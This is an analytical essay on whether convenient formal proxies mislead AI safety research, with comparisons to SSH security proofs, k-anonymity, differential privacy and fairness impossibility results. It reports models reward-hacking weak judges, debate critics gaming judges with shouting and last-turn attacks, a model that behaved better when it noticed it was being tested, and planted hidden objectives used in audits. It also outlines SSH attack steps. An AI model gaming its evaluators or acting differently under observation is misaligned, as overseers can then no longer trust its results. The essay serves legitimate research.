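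A later protocol tries to win this back. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice gives an answer and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim. In each round, Bob's new estimates have to fit the figure he gave before, and in the last round a human judgement takes their place. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong.

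Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01 at most, so she has almost nothing to gain. Under the old rules, Bob would have lost unless he found the false claim.

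The proof still assumes that the AI knows the answer to every subquestion in an honest argument, that training brings both debaters close to their best strategies, and that the final human judgement is right.

It also needs *stability*. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong must be at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can guarantee that one of them fails. If the only honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, even when both debaters know the answer is correct.

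The protocol improves most on simpler ones when each argument splits into many subclaims and ρ stays small. But the bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the theorem is useful only when there are few of them.

Stability was also hard to define. In a footnote to the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and that three researchers who have since become coauthors found and fixed the mistake. They now say that they "mitigate" obfuscation, which is more accurate than the "avoiding" in their title. The repair matters because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an outline of how a developer might argue that a system is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way one of its central claims could fail, and points to this protocol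 as a possible solution.

So far there is little evidence on whether anyone can train it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried with a one-billion-parameter language model and reading passages of up to several thousand words, but the debaters settled into useless strategies. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the theorem's incentives and how models learn, and deny that the model's size was the whole problem. Their experiment can't establish this, since they tried only a very small model. They also trained the estimator to match an answer key, while in the theorem it tries to win the game.

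### What judges do

The theorems allow for some randomness in human judgement, but not for consistent weaknesses that a debater could learn to exploit. Recent experiments have mostly been about judges with such weaknesses.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The researchers recruited 507 non-experts to judge pairs of statements about obscure scientific topics, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called *consultancy*, where a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly did better, though 57.6% is not much above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence,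 raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

Results were less consistent with model judges than with human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Developers who train models on millions of examples will need model judges for nearly all of them, so these results matter more for training than those from human judges.

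Consultancy is easy to beat in such studies because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *open* consultancy, the AI argues for whatever it thinks is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies with human judges, states that there was no known published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' study doesn't fill that gap, since they assigned the consultant a side.

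Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did use the harder comparison, though with model judges. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that equally weights recognizing right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it.

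Removing the rebuttals changed nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. This fits poorly with the 2018 analogy, in which adding rounds lets the judge decide harder questions. But these models had no training in debate, and extra rounds may matter more once a model has learned to fool the judge. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, which simulates training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge likes best, longer debates made the judge harder to fool.

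Researchers at Google DeepMind have now tested debate at scale as a way to train models, as Irving and colleagues had proposed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They withheld the true answers from the judge and used them to measure progress. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

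The two-point gain is modest. The slower decline matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also gamed the debate. In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". With no length limit, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed, so the team limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* reports that critics in a separate project learned to call a solution correct in their first turn and attack it in their last, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving, perhaps because a good one was still the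 best available defence.

In these runs, it was sometimes easier to attack a true answer than to defend it. Both teams also worked on mathematics because it has an answer key, although debate is meant for questions without one. The second team says it measured accuracy because that was convenient, but would rather have measured honesty. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and summarizing long documents among the tasks that need debate, but nobody has yet shown that the gains carry over to those tasks.

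### A score for understanding

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. They have a harder time choosing a score because there is no answer key for checking whether they have understood the model.

A model's activations rarely have one number for each concept. Researchers suspect that a model stores many concepts as overlapping combinations of numbers and uses only a few of them at a time. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small extra network that tries to pull these apart. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

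f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets W, V, b and c. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, which grows as the rebuilt activation x̂ moves away from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much it counts. (Newer designs use other penalties.)

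This loss is convenient because it needs no labels, works on any model, and lets two laboratories compare their results. The bridging argument is that if a few features are enough to rebuild each activation, those features are probably the concepts the model uses. This seemed plausible because people who looked at the text that activated a feature could often name the feature.

But a low loss can come from the wrong features. Suppose a model represents a dog by adding an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction, at right angles and each of length 1. An SAE with a feature for each is penalized for a total strength of 2 whenever a dog appears. A single feature of length 1 pointing along their sum rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the "animal" feature stays off for dogs, which researchers call feature absorption. Anyone who used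 that feature to detect animals would miss every dog.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measured how large the gap can be, using artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. SAEs may do better on real activations, but nobody can run the same check on a real model because nobody knows its true features.

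### Losing to a linear probe

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data.

Their baseline was a *linear probe*, one of the simplest detectors. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The SAE version did the same with a small set of SAE features in place of the raw activation. One could reasonably expect it to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a feature that stood for harmful intent should respond to it in any wording, while an ordinary probe might pick up quirks of the training examples.

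The ordinary probe performed best and was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Adapting the SAEs to chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs. It announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", though it kept SAEs as a tool.

A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), had similar results. Neel Nanda, the head of the DeepMind team, supervised it through a training programme. The study compared SAE probes with standard ones in difficult conditions, such as scarce data or mislabelled examples. In every condition, plain logistic regression, another way to fit a linear probe, did better on average. Simple methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding badly labelled datasets and misleading correlations, which SAEs had seemed good at.

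In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that they wanted SAEs to win and were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also describe SAEs as the hot topic of their field for the previous year and a half, when most studies scored them on reconstruction error and similar measures.

This is some of the better evidence of crowding out in AI safety. A small field gave a large share of its attention to the formal problem, and when that problem lost its appeal, at least one leading team moved to problems closer to the target. But the diversion was short compared with the decade image researchers spent on small perturbations. Interpretability researchers who had built SAEs themselves published serious negative results within about two years of the first big SAE papers.

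### The case for the defence

Before 2025, researchers had successfully used SAEs to remove gender bias from a classifier and to find undesirable features in a model that scores chatbot answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* objects that each of these studies examined a single case, with baselines of varying quality. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well for the biased classifier too.

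Peng, Movva and colleagues give a better reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that SAEs may be a poor way to act on known concepts, but argue that SAEs are good at discovering unknown ones. They say this distinction separates the published failures from the successes, and they propose using SAEs to audit models and in the social sciences.

The distinction is fair, because anyone who can train a linear probe for harmful intent already has labeled examples of it. DeepMind's task therefore couldn't show whether an SAE would reveal a problem that had no labels, which is arguably what a safety team most needs to know. But SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. In one exercise, auditors used SAEs and other tools to search for an objective that their colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Ordinary semantic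 search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, was a good baseline there too.

### Could the new tasks go the same way?

In December 2025 the same Google DeepMind team generalized the lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, with progress measured on *proxy tasks*. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

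Supporters like a result about Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that often noticed when it was being tested. The model misbehaved in 0% of certain tests, but in 8% after researchers subtracted from its activations a direction that represented awareness of being tested. The researchers didn't need a complete account of the network to do this, and the result addressed a question that a developer has to answer before a release. However, 8% is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves only if the subtraction stopped it from noticing the test and didn't change its behaviour in any other way.

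Two reviews, both titled *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, raise Goodhart's law as a concern about proxy tasks. The law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The first review endorses the new approach but finds no account of how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking its goal. The second warns that the more researchers optimize a task, the more likely it is to drift from its goal. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blogger named Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

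Work on detecting harmful intent shows that the danger is real. A team could spend years improving detectors on labelled prompts, where a probe that needs little compute is nearly perfect, and learn nothing about harms that nobody has labelled. But proxy tasks have an advantage over the SAE loss, because researchers can use them to compare any methods. They could use the loss only to compare SAEs with each other, so it could never reveal that all of them were worse than a linear probe. Testing on a task can publicly show that a popular method is worse than the alternatives, but it doesn't protect researchers against a badly chosen task.

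A commenter on the essay's Alignment Forum version raises a different objection: it is nearly impossible to say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a good reason for a field to keep some people on basic questions. It is a weaker defence of SAEs, because their supporters had said what they expected SAEs to be good for, and detecting concepts inside a model was one of the main uses they expected.

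## How did cryptography, data privacy and fairness research find and repair such gaps?

Interpretability researchers took about two years to find that a popular score was misleading. Cryptographers, privacy researchers and fairness researchers have a longer history of similar problems. In each field, researchers relied on a formal definition and then found that it left out something they cared about. How they found and repaired these gaps differed from field to field.

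### What a security proof establishes

Cryptographers can rarely prove unconditionally that a cipher is secure, because they would have to rule out every possible algorithm for breaking it. Instead, they prove that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring very large numbers. The proof, called a *reduction*, gives a method for turning any successful attack into a program that solves the hard problem, so the attack is impossible if no such program can exist.

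"Break" needs an exact meaning, and cryptographers supply it with a game. According to *Formalization of security* (2026), the overwhelming majority of modern proofs build on a model by Goldwasser and Micali, in which attacker and system are both programs that may use randomness. A typical game for encryption goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
2. A referee flips a hidden coin and encrypts one of them.
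3. The attacker may ask the referee to encrypt other messages and, in stronger versions, to decrypt anything except the answer to step 2.
4. The attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted.

The attacker's *advantage* is |Pr(right guess) − 1/2|, which is 0 for someone who guesses at random. A theorem puts a limit on it. Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, prove one for a related game, in which the attacker tries to get forged or reordered messages past the receiver:

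advantage ≤ ε_tag + ε_cipher + 2^(−8(B−5))

Here ε_tag is the chance of forging the tag that authenticates a message, ε_cipher is the advantage in telling the cipher's output from random numbers, and B is the block size in bytes. With 16-byte blocks, the last term is 2⁻⁸⁸. Unless the tag or the cipher is weak, the attacker has practically no chance of winning this game. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can do something the game's rules leave out.

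### An attack from outside the game

SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer, splits traffic into packets. Each packet starts with a four-byte number giving its length, followed by the data and some padding. The sender encrypts all of this, including the length, and appends an authentication tag.

Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme*, showed that the SSH scheme was insecure, proposed several fixes, and proved that the modified versions were secure. In a draft internet standard (2005), they told programmers that software with the draft's changes would "provably resist" several classes of attack. The proofs use a game in which a referee receives a complete ciphertext and returns either the message or a single error symbol.

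A real SSH receiver can't work that way, because only the packet itself reveals how long it is. The receiver has to decrypt the first block, read the length, wait for that much data and then check the tag. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, turned this into an attack on the usual way of encrypting SSH traffic, called CBC. In CBC, a receiver recovers each block of plaintext from two neighbouring blocks of ciphertext:

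pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ D(cᵢ)

D decrypts a single block, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The attacker doesn't know the key and can't compute D, but the receiver can:

1. Record a ciphertext block c* whose plaintext p* is secret, and the block c*₋₁ that came before it.
2. When the connection is quiet, send c* again as the start of a new packet.
3. The receiver computes p′ = cₙ ⊕ D(c*), where cₙ is the last block it received, and reads the first 32 bits of p′ as a length.
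4. Send random data, one block at a time, until the receiver reports a bad tag. The amount of data it waited for reveals the length.
5. Calculate the first 32 bits of p* = c*₋₁ ⊕ p′ ⊕ cₙ.

Suppose the blocks are four bits long, c*₋₁ is 0110, cₙ is 1100 and the receiver's behaviour reveals that p′ is 0011. The secret is then 0110 ⊕ 0011 ⊕ 1100 = 1001.

OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, immediately rejected implausible lengths, so the full attack worked only about once in 262,144 attempts, and each failure ended the connection. A simpler version recovered 14 bits about once in 16,384 attempts. The danger was greatest for programs that reconnect automatically and send the same password each time, because an attacker could then recover 32 bits using at most 16,400 connections. Albrecht and his colleagues modified a server to speed up their tests. Against an unmodified server, they recovered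 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had.

The attack did more damage to the theory. It relied on a length field, more than one kind of error and delivery of a ciphertext in pieces, none of which the 2002 game included. It would also work against one of the versions that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure, if programmers added that version to OpenSSH in the obvious way. An attacker could even win the original guessing game every time. She would choose one message containing a block that starts with 32 zero bits and another in which the same block starts with the number 32, then replay the encrypted block as the start of a packet. The receiver rejects a length of 0 but waits for more data if the length is 32.

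### Repairing the model, several times

Three of the other versions from 2002 resisted the attack, including one that uses *counter mode*, and a British government agency advised people to switch to counter mode. Paterson and Watson (2010) point out in their slides, *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, that the old proof did not guarantee that counter mode was safe from such attacks. They built a new game in which ciphertext arrives in fragments and the receiver stores them in a buffer, and proved that SSH in counter mode is secure in this game. They describe this as a bridge between the 2002 analysis and the attack that partly invalidated it.

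*A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) corrected and extended a later version of that model, and used it to prove three newer kinds of SSH encryption secure. It also showed that OpenSSH's patch for the 2009 attack had left a timing difference that an attacker could use instead. Researchers had repaired the theory within a year or so of the 2009 attack, but seven years after it, the team's scan of the internet found more than a million servers still open to that attack or a close variant.

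The next surprise was the Terrapin attack of 2024. Both ends of an SSH connection count messages, and the counters keep running when encryption starts. An attacker in the middle adds a harmless message to the unencrypted opening exchange, which puts the client's counter one ahead. She then deletes the server's first encrypted message. The counters match again, so the client accepts the second message without detecting that the first is missing. This worked against two of the three kinds of encryption that the 2016 paper had proved secure, because those proofs cover only the encrypted channel and the attack begins before encryption starts.

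Schwenk and his colleagues, who include the discoverers of Terrapin, have now let the attacker control the counter in the game. Of eight kinds of SSH encryption, four fail even against an attacker who sees only ciphertext, and only one, AES-GCM, withstands all three types of attacker they consider. Counter mode, the 2009 remedy, fails if the attacker knows what the messages contain, though a forgery succeeds only about once in four billion attempts. In the same month, *Crossing the Streams* (2026) described how to recover SSH plaintext by exploiting compression shared by several channels.

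*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a similar history for TLS, which protects web traffic. A 2001 proof left out padding, and a 2003 attack used padding to break the protocol. After the protocol changed, a 2011 proof assumed that all errors look alike, but a 2013 attack told them apart by timing.

### Proofs or definitions?

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had begun a long argument about such cases in 2004 with *Another look at "provable security"*. They think proofs encourage precision and rule out whole categories of attack, but they object to the word "proof". People who hear that someone has proved a system secure expect the certainty of Pythagoras's theorem, and may stop looking for flaws.

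One of their examples is Bluetooth, where two devices agree on a key and their owner checks that both display the same six digits. A 2009 paper gave a "rigorous proof" that this was secure. The proof treated points on a curve as indivisible objects and assumed that the six digits depended on the whole of each point, but in real devices they depended only on the x-coordinates. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann attacked the system by changing the y-coordinates to zero. A quarter of the time, both devices settled on a key of zero, which the attacker knew.

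Koblitz and Menezes also describe a case in which relying on a proof weakened security. The designer of a key-exchange protocol dropped a validation step that seemed unnecessary for his proof. Earlier designers had included the step to stop a known attack, and without it some versions of the protocol were open to that attack again.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, called their claims "utterly wrong". In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) thinks intuition is even less reliable in cryptography than in other sciences, because an attacker will look for whatever the designer didn't expect. When systems with security proofs failed, people blamed the proofs, but he blames bad definitions. For example, if we call a cipher secure when nobody can work out its key, a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends every message unchanged meets the definition.

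The SSH case supports Goldreich's diagnosis, since the definition had failed and a better one led to better proofs. But his remedy depends on noticing what a definition lacks, and the experts needed an attack to show them that theirs had no length field. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, who thought Koblitz had made serious points, describes in *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) a man who planned to prove that an operating system leaked no secrets. Lipton showed him that his formula for "no leaks" was true of every function. The man was not embarrassed and said they would have to find another formula.

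The two sides nearly reverse their positions on the *random oracle model*, in which proofs treat a hash function, a fixed procedure for scrambling data, as if its outputs were truly random. Goldreich thinks the model is a useful sanity check that became a "fetish", and he would like to abolish it. Koblitz and Menezes consider it less risky than some other idealizations. For decades, the only protocols known to be secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function were contrived. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found attacks they call practical on a widely used technique that is sound in the model. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier replied that the situations were still highly contrived and he didn't expect real-world attacks to follow.

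Software can now write and check some of these proofs, which should reduce plain mistakes but doesn't settle the older dispute. *ShannonProver* (2026), which describes one such system, warns that an accepted proof doesn't establish that the model captures every property of an implementation.

### A privacy guarantee that kept its promise

Suppose a hospital wants to publish patient records for research. Removing names isn't enough, because an attacker may recognize someone from her age and postcode. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* calls such columns *quasi-identifiers*, meaning those that we assume the attacker knows. Sweeney (2002), in *K-Anonymity*, proposed that each person in a published table should be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 other people in it. The hospital can achieve this by blurring the quasi-identifiers until every combination belongs to at least k patients. Here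 is a table with k = 3:

| Postcode | Age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 902** | 20–29 | Asthma |
| 902** | 20–29 | Diabetes |
| 902** | 20–29 | Influenza |
| 917** | 30–39 | Leukaemia |
| 917** | 30–39 | Leukaemia |
| 917** | 30–39 | Leukaemia |

Ruth is 34 and lives in ZIP code 91755, and her employer knows that she was a patient. He has only a one in three chance of picking out her row, as the definition requires, but he knows that she has leukaemia because all three rows that could be hers list it. The definition makes her row hard to identify, but it does not protect her diagnosis, which Ruth wanted to keep private.

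By 2006 researchers had published this objection and a patch called *l-diversity*, which requires at least l different diagnoses in each group. The patch still leaves a gap when one diagnosis is much more common than the others. If 98 people in a group of 100 have leukaemia, one has asthma and one has diabetes, the group has three diagnoses, but the employer can still be 98% sure of a leukaemia diagnosis.

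A deeper problem appears when two tables include the same person. Suppose Ruth visited two hospitals, and each published a table that meets both definitions. Her group in the first table contains leukaemia, asthma and influenza, and her group in the second contains leukaemia, diabetes and an ulcer. If both hospitals treated her for the same condition, it must be leukaemia. No property of a single table can prevent this, because a hospital doesn't know what others will publish.

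### Differential privacy and what it leaves out

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith took a different approach in 2006. They put the requirement on the procedure that produces the answer, not on the published table. A randomized procedure M is *ε-differentially private* if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

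So whatever the procedure publishes, it would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing without Ruth's data. The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities have to be.

An old survey method meets the definition. Each patient privately flips a coin and, if it lands heads, answers truthfully whether she has the illness. If it lands tails, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A sick person therefore says yes with probability 3/4 and a healthy one with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If Ruth's employer thought she had a 10% chance of being ill, learning that she said yes would raise that to 25%. The hospital can still estimate the illness rate, because the expected share of yeses is 1/4 plus half the true rate. If 300 of 1,000 patients say yes, it estimates that about 10% are ill.

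If Ruth answers twice with fresh coins, the two values of ε add up, so the ratio rises to at most 9, and two yeses would bring the employer's estimate to 50%. Unlike k-anonymity's, this guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker already knows, and it weakens by a known amount when people combine releases. Many researchers switched from k-anonymity for these reasons, although it remains common in practice because it is simple and adds no noise.

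Differential privacy leaves much unaddressed. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium whether or not he took part, and differential privacy does not count this as a breach of his privacy. It protects one record at a time, so it offers less protection to a family whose records reveal the same secret. It also doesn't address whether the data should be collected at all.

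The mathematics also doesn't determine the value of ε. The US Census Bureau chose about 17 for the figures on people in its 2020 redistricting data. Taken literally, this allows one person's record to change the probability of an output by a factor of over 20 million. The practical protection may be far better than this worst case, but the evidence for that has to come from tests, not from the theorem. The SSH problem also recurred here. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that textbook implementations leaked data because the proofs were about real numbers, while computers round them.

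In 2024 Tramèr and Carlini, with Gautam Kamath, argued that calling a model "privacy-preserving" can mislead even when the theorem holds. Developers often train a model on text or pictures from the open web and apply differential privacy only to a smaller dataset used afterwards. The theorem covers only that second dataset, but people may also have put sensitive things on the web without expecting a model to learn them.

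### When fairness criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Among people who weren't rearrested within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both sides used a reasonable definition of fairness, but COMPAS met only the company's.

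Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose a program flags people in two groups who reoffend at different rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Reoffenders the program misses | 20% | 20% |
| Harmless people it flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

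A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag. The general formula is

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

where FPR is the share of harmless people flagged, p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR is the share of reoffenders flagged. If PPV and TPR are the same for both groups and p isn't, FPR has to differ, unless the flags are never wrong or never right. We could raise FPR in group B to 20% by flagging 12 more harmless people, but then only half of its flagged members would reoffend.

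Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores such as "30% risk". They asked for scores that are accurate on average in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score x in both groups, and everyone else to have the same average score y. Accuracy means that a group's average score equals its rate of reoffending:

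px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = p(1 − x)/(1 − p)

Two groups with different values of p can share x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means the scores must predict perfectly.

These proofs, published within months of the controversy, showed that the criteria can't all be satisfied at once. They don't show which criterion matters most. They also assume the data record who reoffends, but the data usually record arrests, and police are more likely to arrest some people who break the law than others.

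### The formalism trap and a defence of formalism

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues described five mistakes that computer scientists make when they bring fairness into their own framework. One is the *formalism trap*, assuming that a mathematical definition can capture what people mean by fairness. They give three reasons why it can't. First, fairness often depends on the procedure, so an employer may lawfully dismiss someone for poor work but not for her race, though the outcome is identical. Second, it depends on the setting. Third, people continue to dispute what fairness means in courts and in politics, so mathematics can't settle which definition to use.

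This criticism is more radical than the 2009 attack on SSH. Albrecht and his colleagues found something missing from the model, and others could add it, but Selbst and his colleagues doubt that any addition would be enough. Even with a better formula for error rates, a court would still have to decide whether it should jail people based on a prediction.

Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues defended formal work in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020). They agree that it can't replace political argument but think it can help by measuring a problem, forcing people to state their aims, and showing that a technical promise is impossible to keep. COMPAS illustrates all three. ProPublica's complaint was about a difference in error rates, so nobody could have made it precisely without a formal criterion, and the theorems then showed that better engineering alone wouldn't remove the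 conflict.

Later work has reduced the reach of the impossibility results without refuting them. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that many models can nearly meet several criteria at once if we accept small differences between groups. The formula shows that this is plausible when the groups' underlying rates are close. With reoffending rates of 22% and 20% instead of 50% and 20%, and everything else as in the table, the program would flag 5.6% and 5% of people who would not reoffend. Accepting small differences helps very little where the rates are far apart, which is where the arguments are fiercest. Ben Green (2022) would rather change what the score leads to. Fewer people would mind being wrongly flagged if it meant help with housing instead of jail.

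### Which warnings can AI safety expect?

Attacks are the most persuasive of these signals. Nobody could dispute the 32 bits that Albrecht and his colleagues recovered, and the attack pointed to what the model lacked. Image classifiers suffered many working attacks too, but researchers kept the small-perturbation problem for years. Most of those attacks followed the rules of the formal problem, so they exposed weak defences without casting doubt on the problem itself. The SSH attack exposed a gap in the model because it broke the model's rules. When Gilmer and colleagues questioned the rules of the image problem in 2018, they had mostly sketches of possible attackers to offer, which are easier to ignore than a working attack.

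AI safety researchers can expect useful attacks wherever someone can provoke a failure today and recognize it. Prompt injection allows both, since anyone can check whether the agent sent the email that the injected text requested. Jailbreaks are easier to provoke than to recognize. If a model hides its aims, researchers may be unable to do either. They can plant a hidden aim in a model and test whether their colleagues' methods find it, which could expose a bad method early. However, aims that arise on their own may not look like planted ones.

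Counterexamples and impossibility proofs come sooner, because nobody has to build the system first. The leukaemia example, for instance, needs only a six-row table. Safety research already has several warnings of this sort, including Carey's robot with the wrong sign in its reward and the arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Such warnings take the least work to produce and arrive in time more reliably than the others. But they apply only to what someone has already formalized, so they can't reveal a danger that every model omits. People can also dismiss them as contrived, as they did for decades with the counterexamples to the random oracle model.

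Failures in use can expose something that nobody thought to model, but only after someone has been harmed, and only if others can check what happened. ProPublica could count errors because thousands of defendants had both scores and arrest records. Everyday AI failures, such as agents that cheat at coding tasks, will produce plenty of similar evidence. For a catastrophe, such evidence would come too late. The seven years between a security proof for SSH and an attack on it were tolerable because a broken protocol can be patched, although a million servers remain unpatched.

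AI may shorten the wait for attacks. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested AI models on 142 cryptographic algorithms, all but four of which had no published practical attack that its authors could find. Two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, independently found the same, apparently new, way to recover the full key of a cipher called SpoC using two queries. A program can immediately confirm that a recovered key is correct, which makes the task well suited to AI. AI should therefore speed up correction most where success is easy to verify, and much less for questions such as whether a model is honest, where researchers lack a test they trust.

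## Why do convenient formalizations win?

Researchers, like AI systems, make the fastest progress where they can easily tell whether they have succeeded. This can lead them to work on the wrong problem, like the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) says he thinks most AI safety researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on rather than the ones that matter most. He takes this as given, since answering everyone's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, and tries to explain how it happened. His explanation is useful even to people who reject the premise, because parts of it should hold wherever nobody can measure what matters most.

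### Who gets to carry on

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months to spend. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people can't check for themselves. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. He gets a small but tangible result and feels he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders can see that he has produced something but not how much it has improved humanity's chances, so they keep paying him.

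Easy problems can take over a field without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Suppose 100 people enter a field, 50 to work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year half of those on hard problems leave, but only a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years, about 6 people are left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. The easy problems now have 85% of the field, although nobody has switched to them. These rates are invented, but the share working on easy problems grows whenever people leave the hard ones at a higher rate.

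Wentworth admits that the easy problems could still be the right ones, because the process he describes favours people who work on them whether or not their work matters. His model is a reason not to treat a problem's popularity as evidence of its importance, but it can't show that popular work is useless.

His choice of example is also open to challenge. One reply called him massively overconfident about debate, since theoretical worst-case objections don't rule out a messy solution that works. In a later Google DeepMind experiment, a critic slowed the decline in a model's accuracy during training, which gives that reply some support. Bob's successors have produced something a developer might use, though it may not be what the field needs most.

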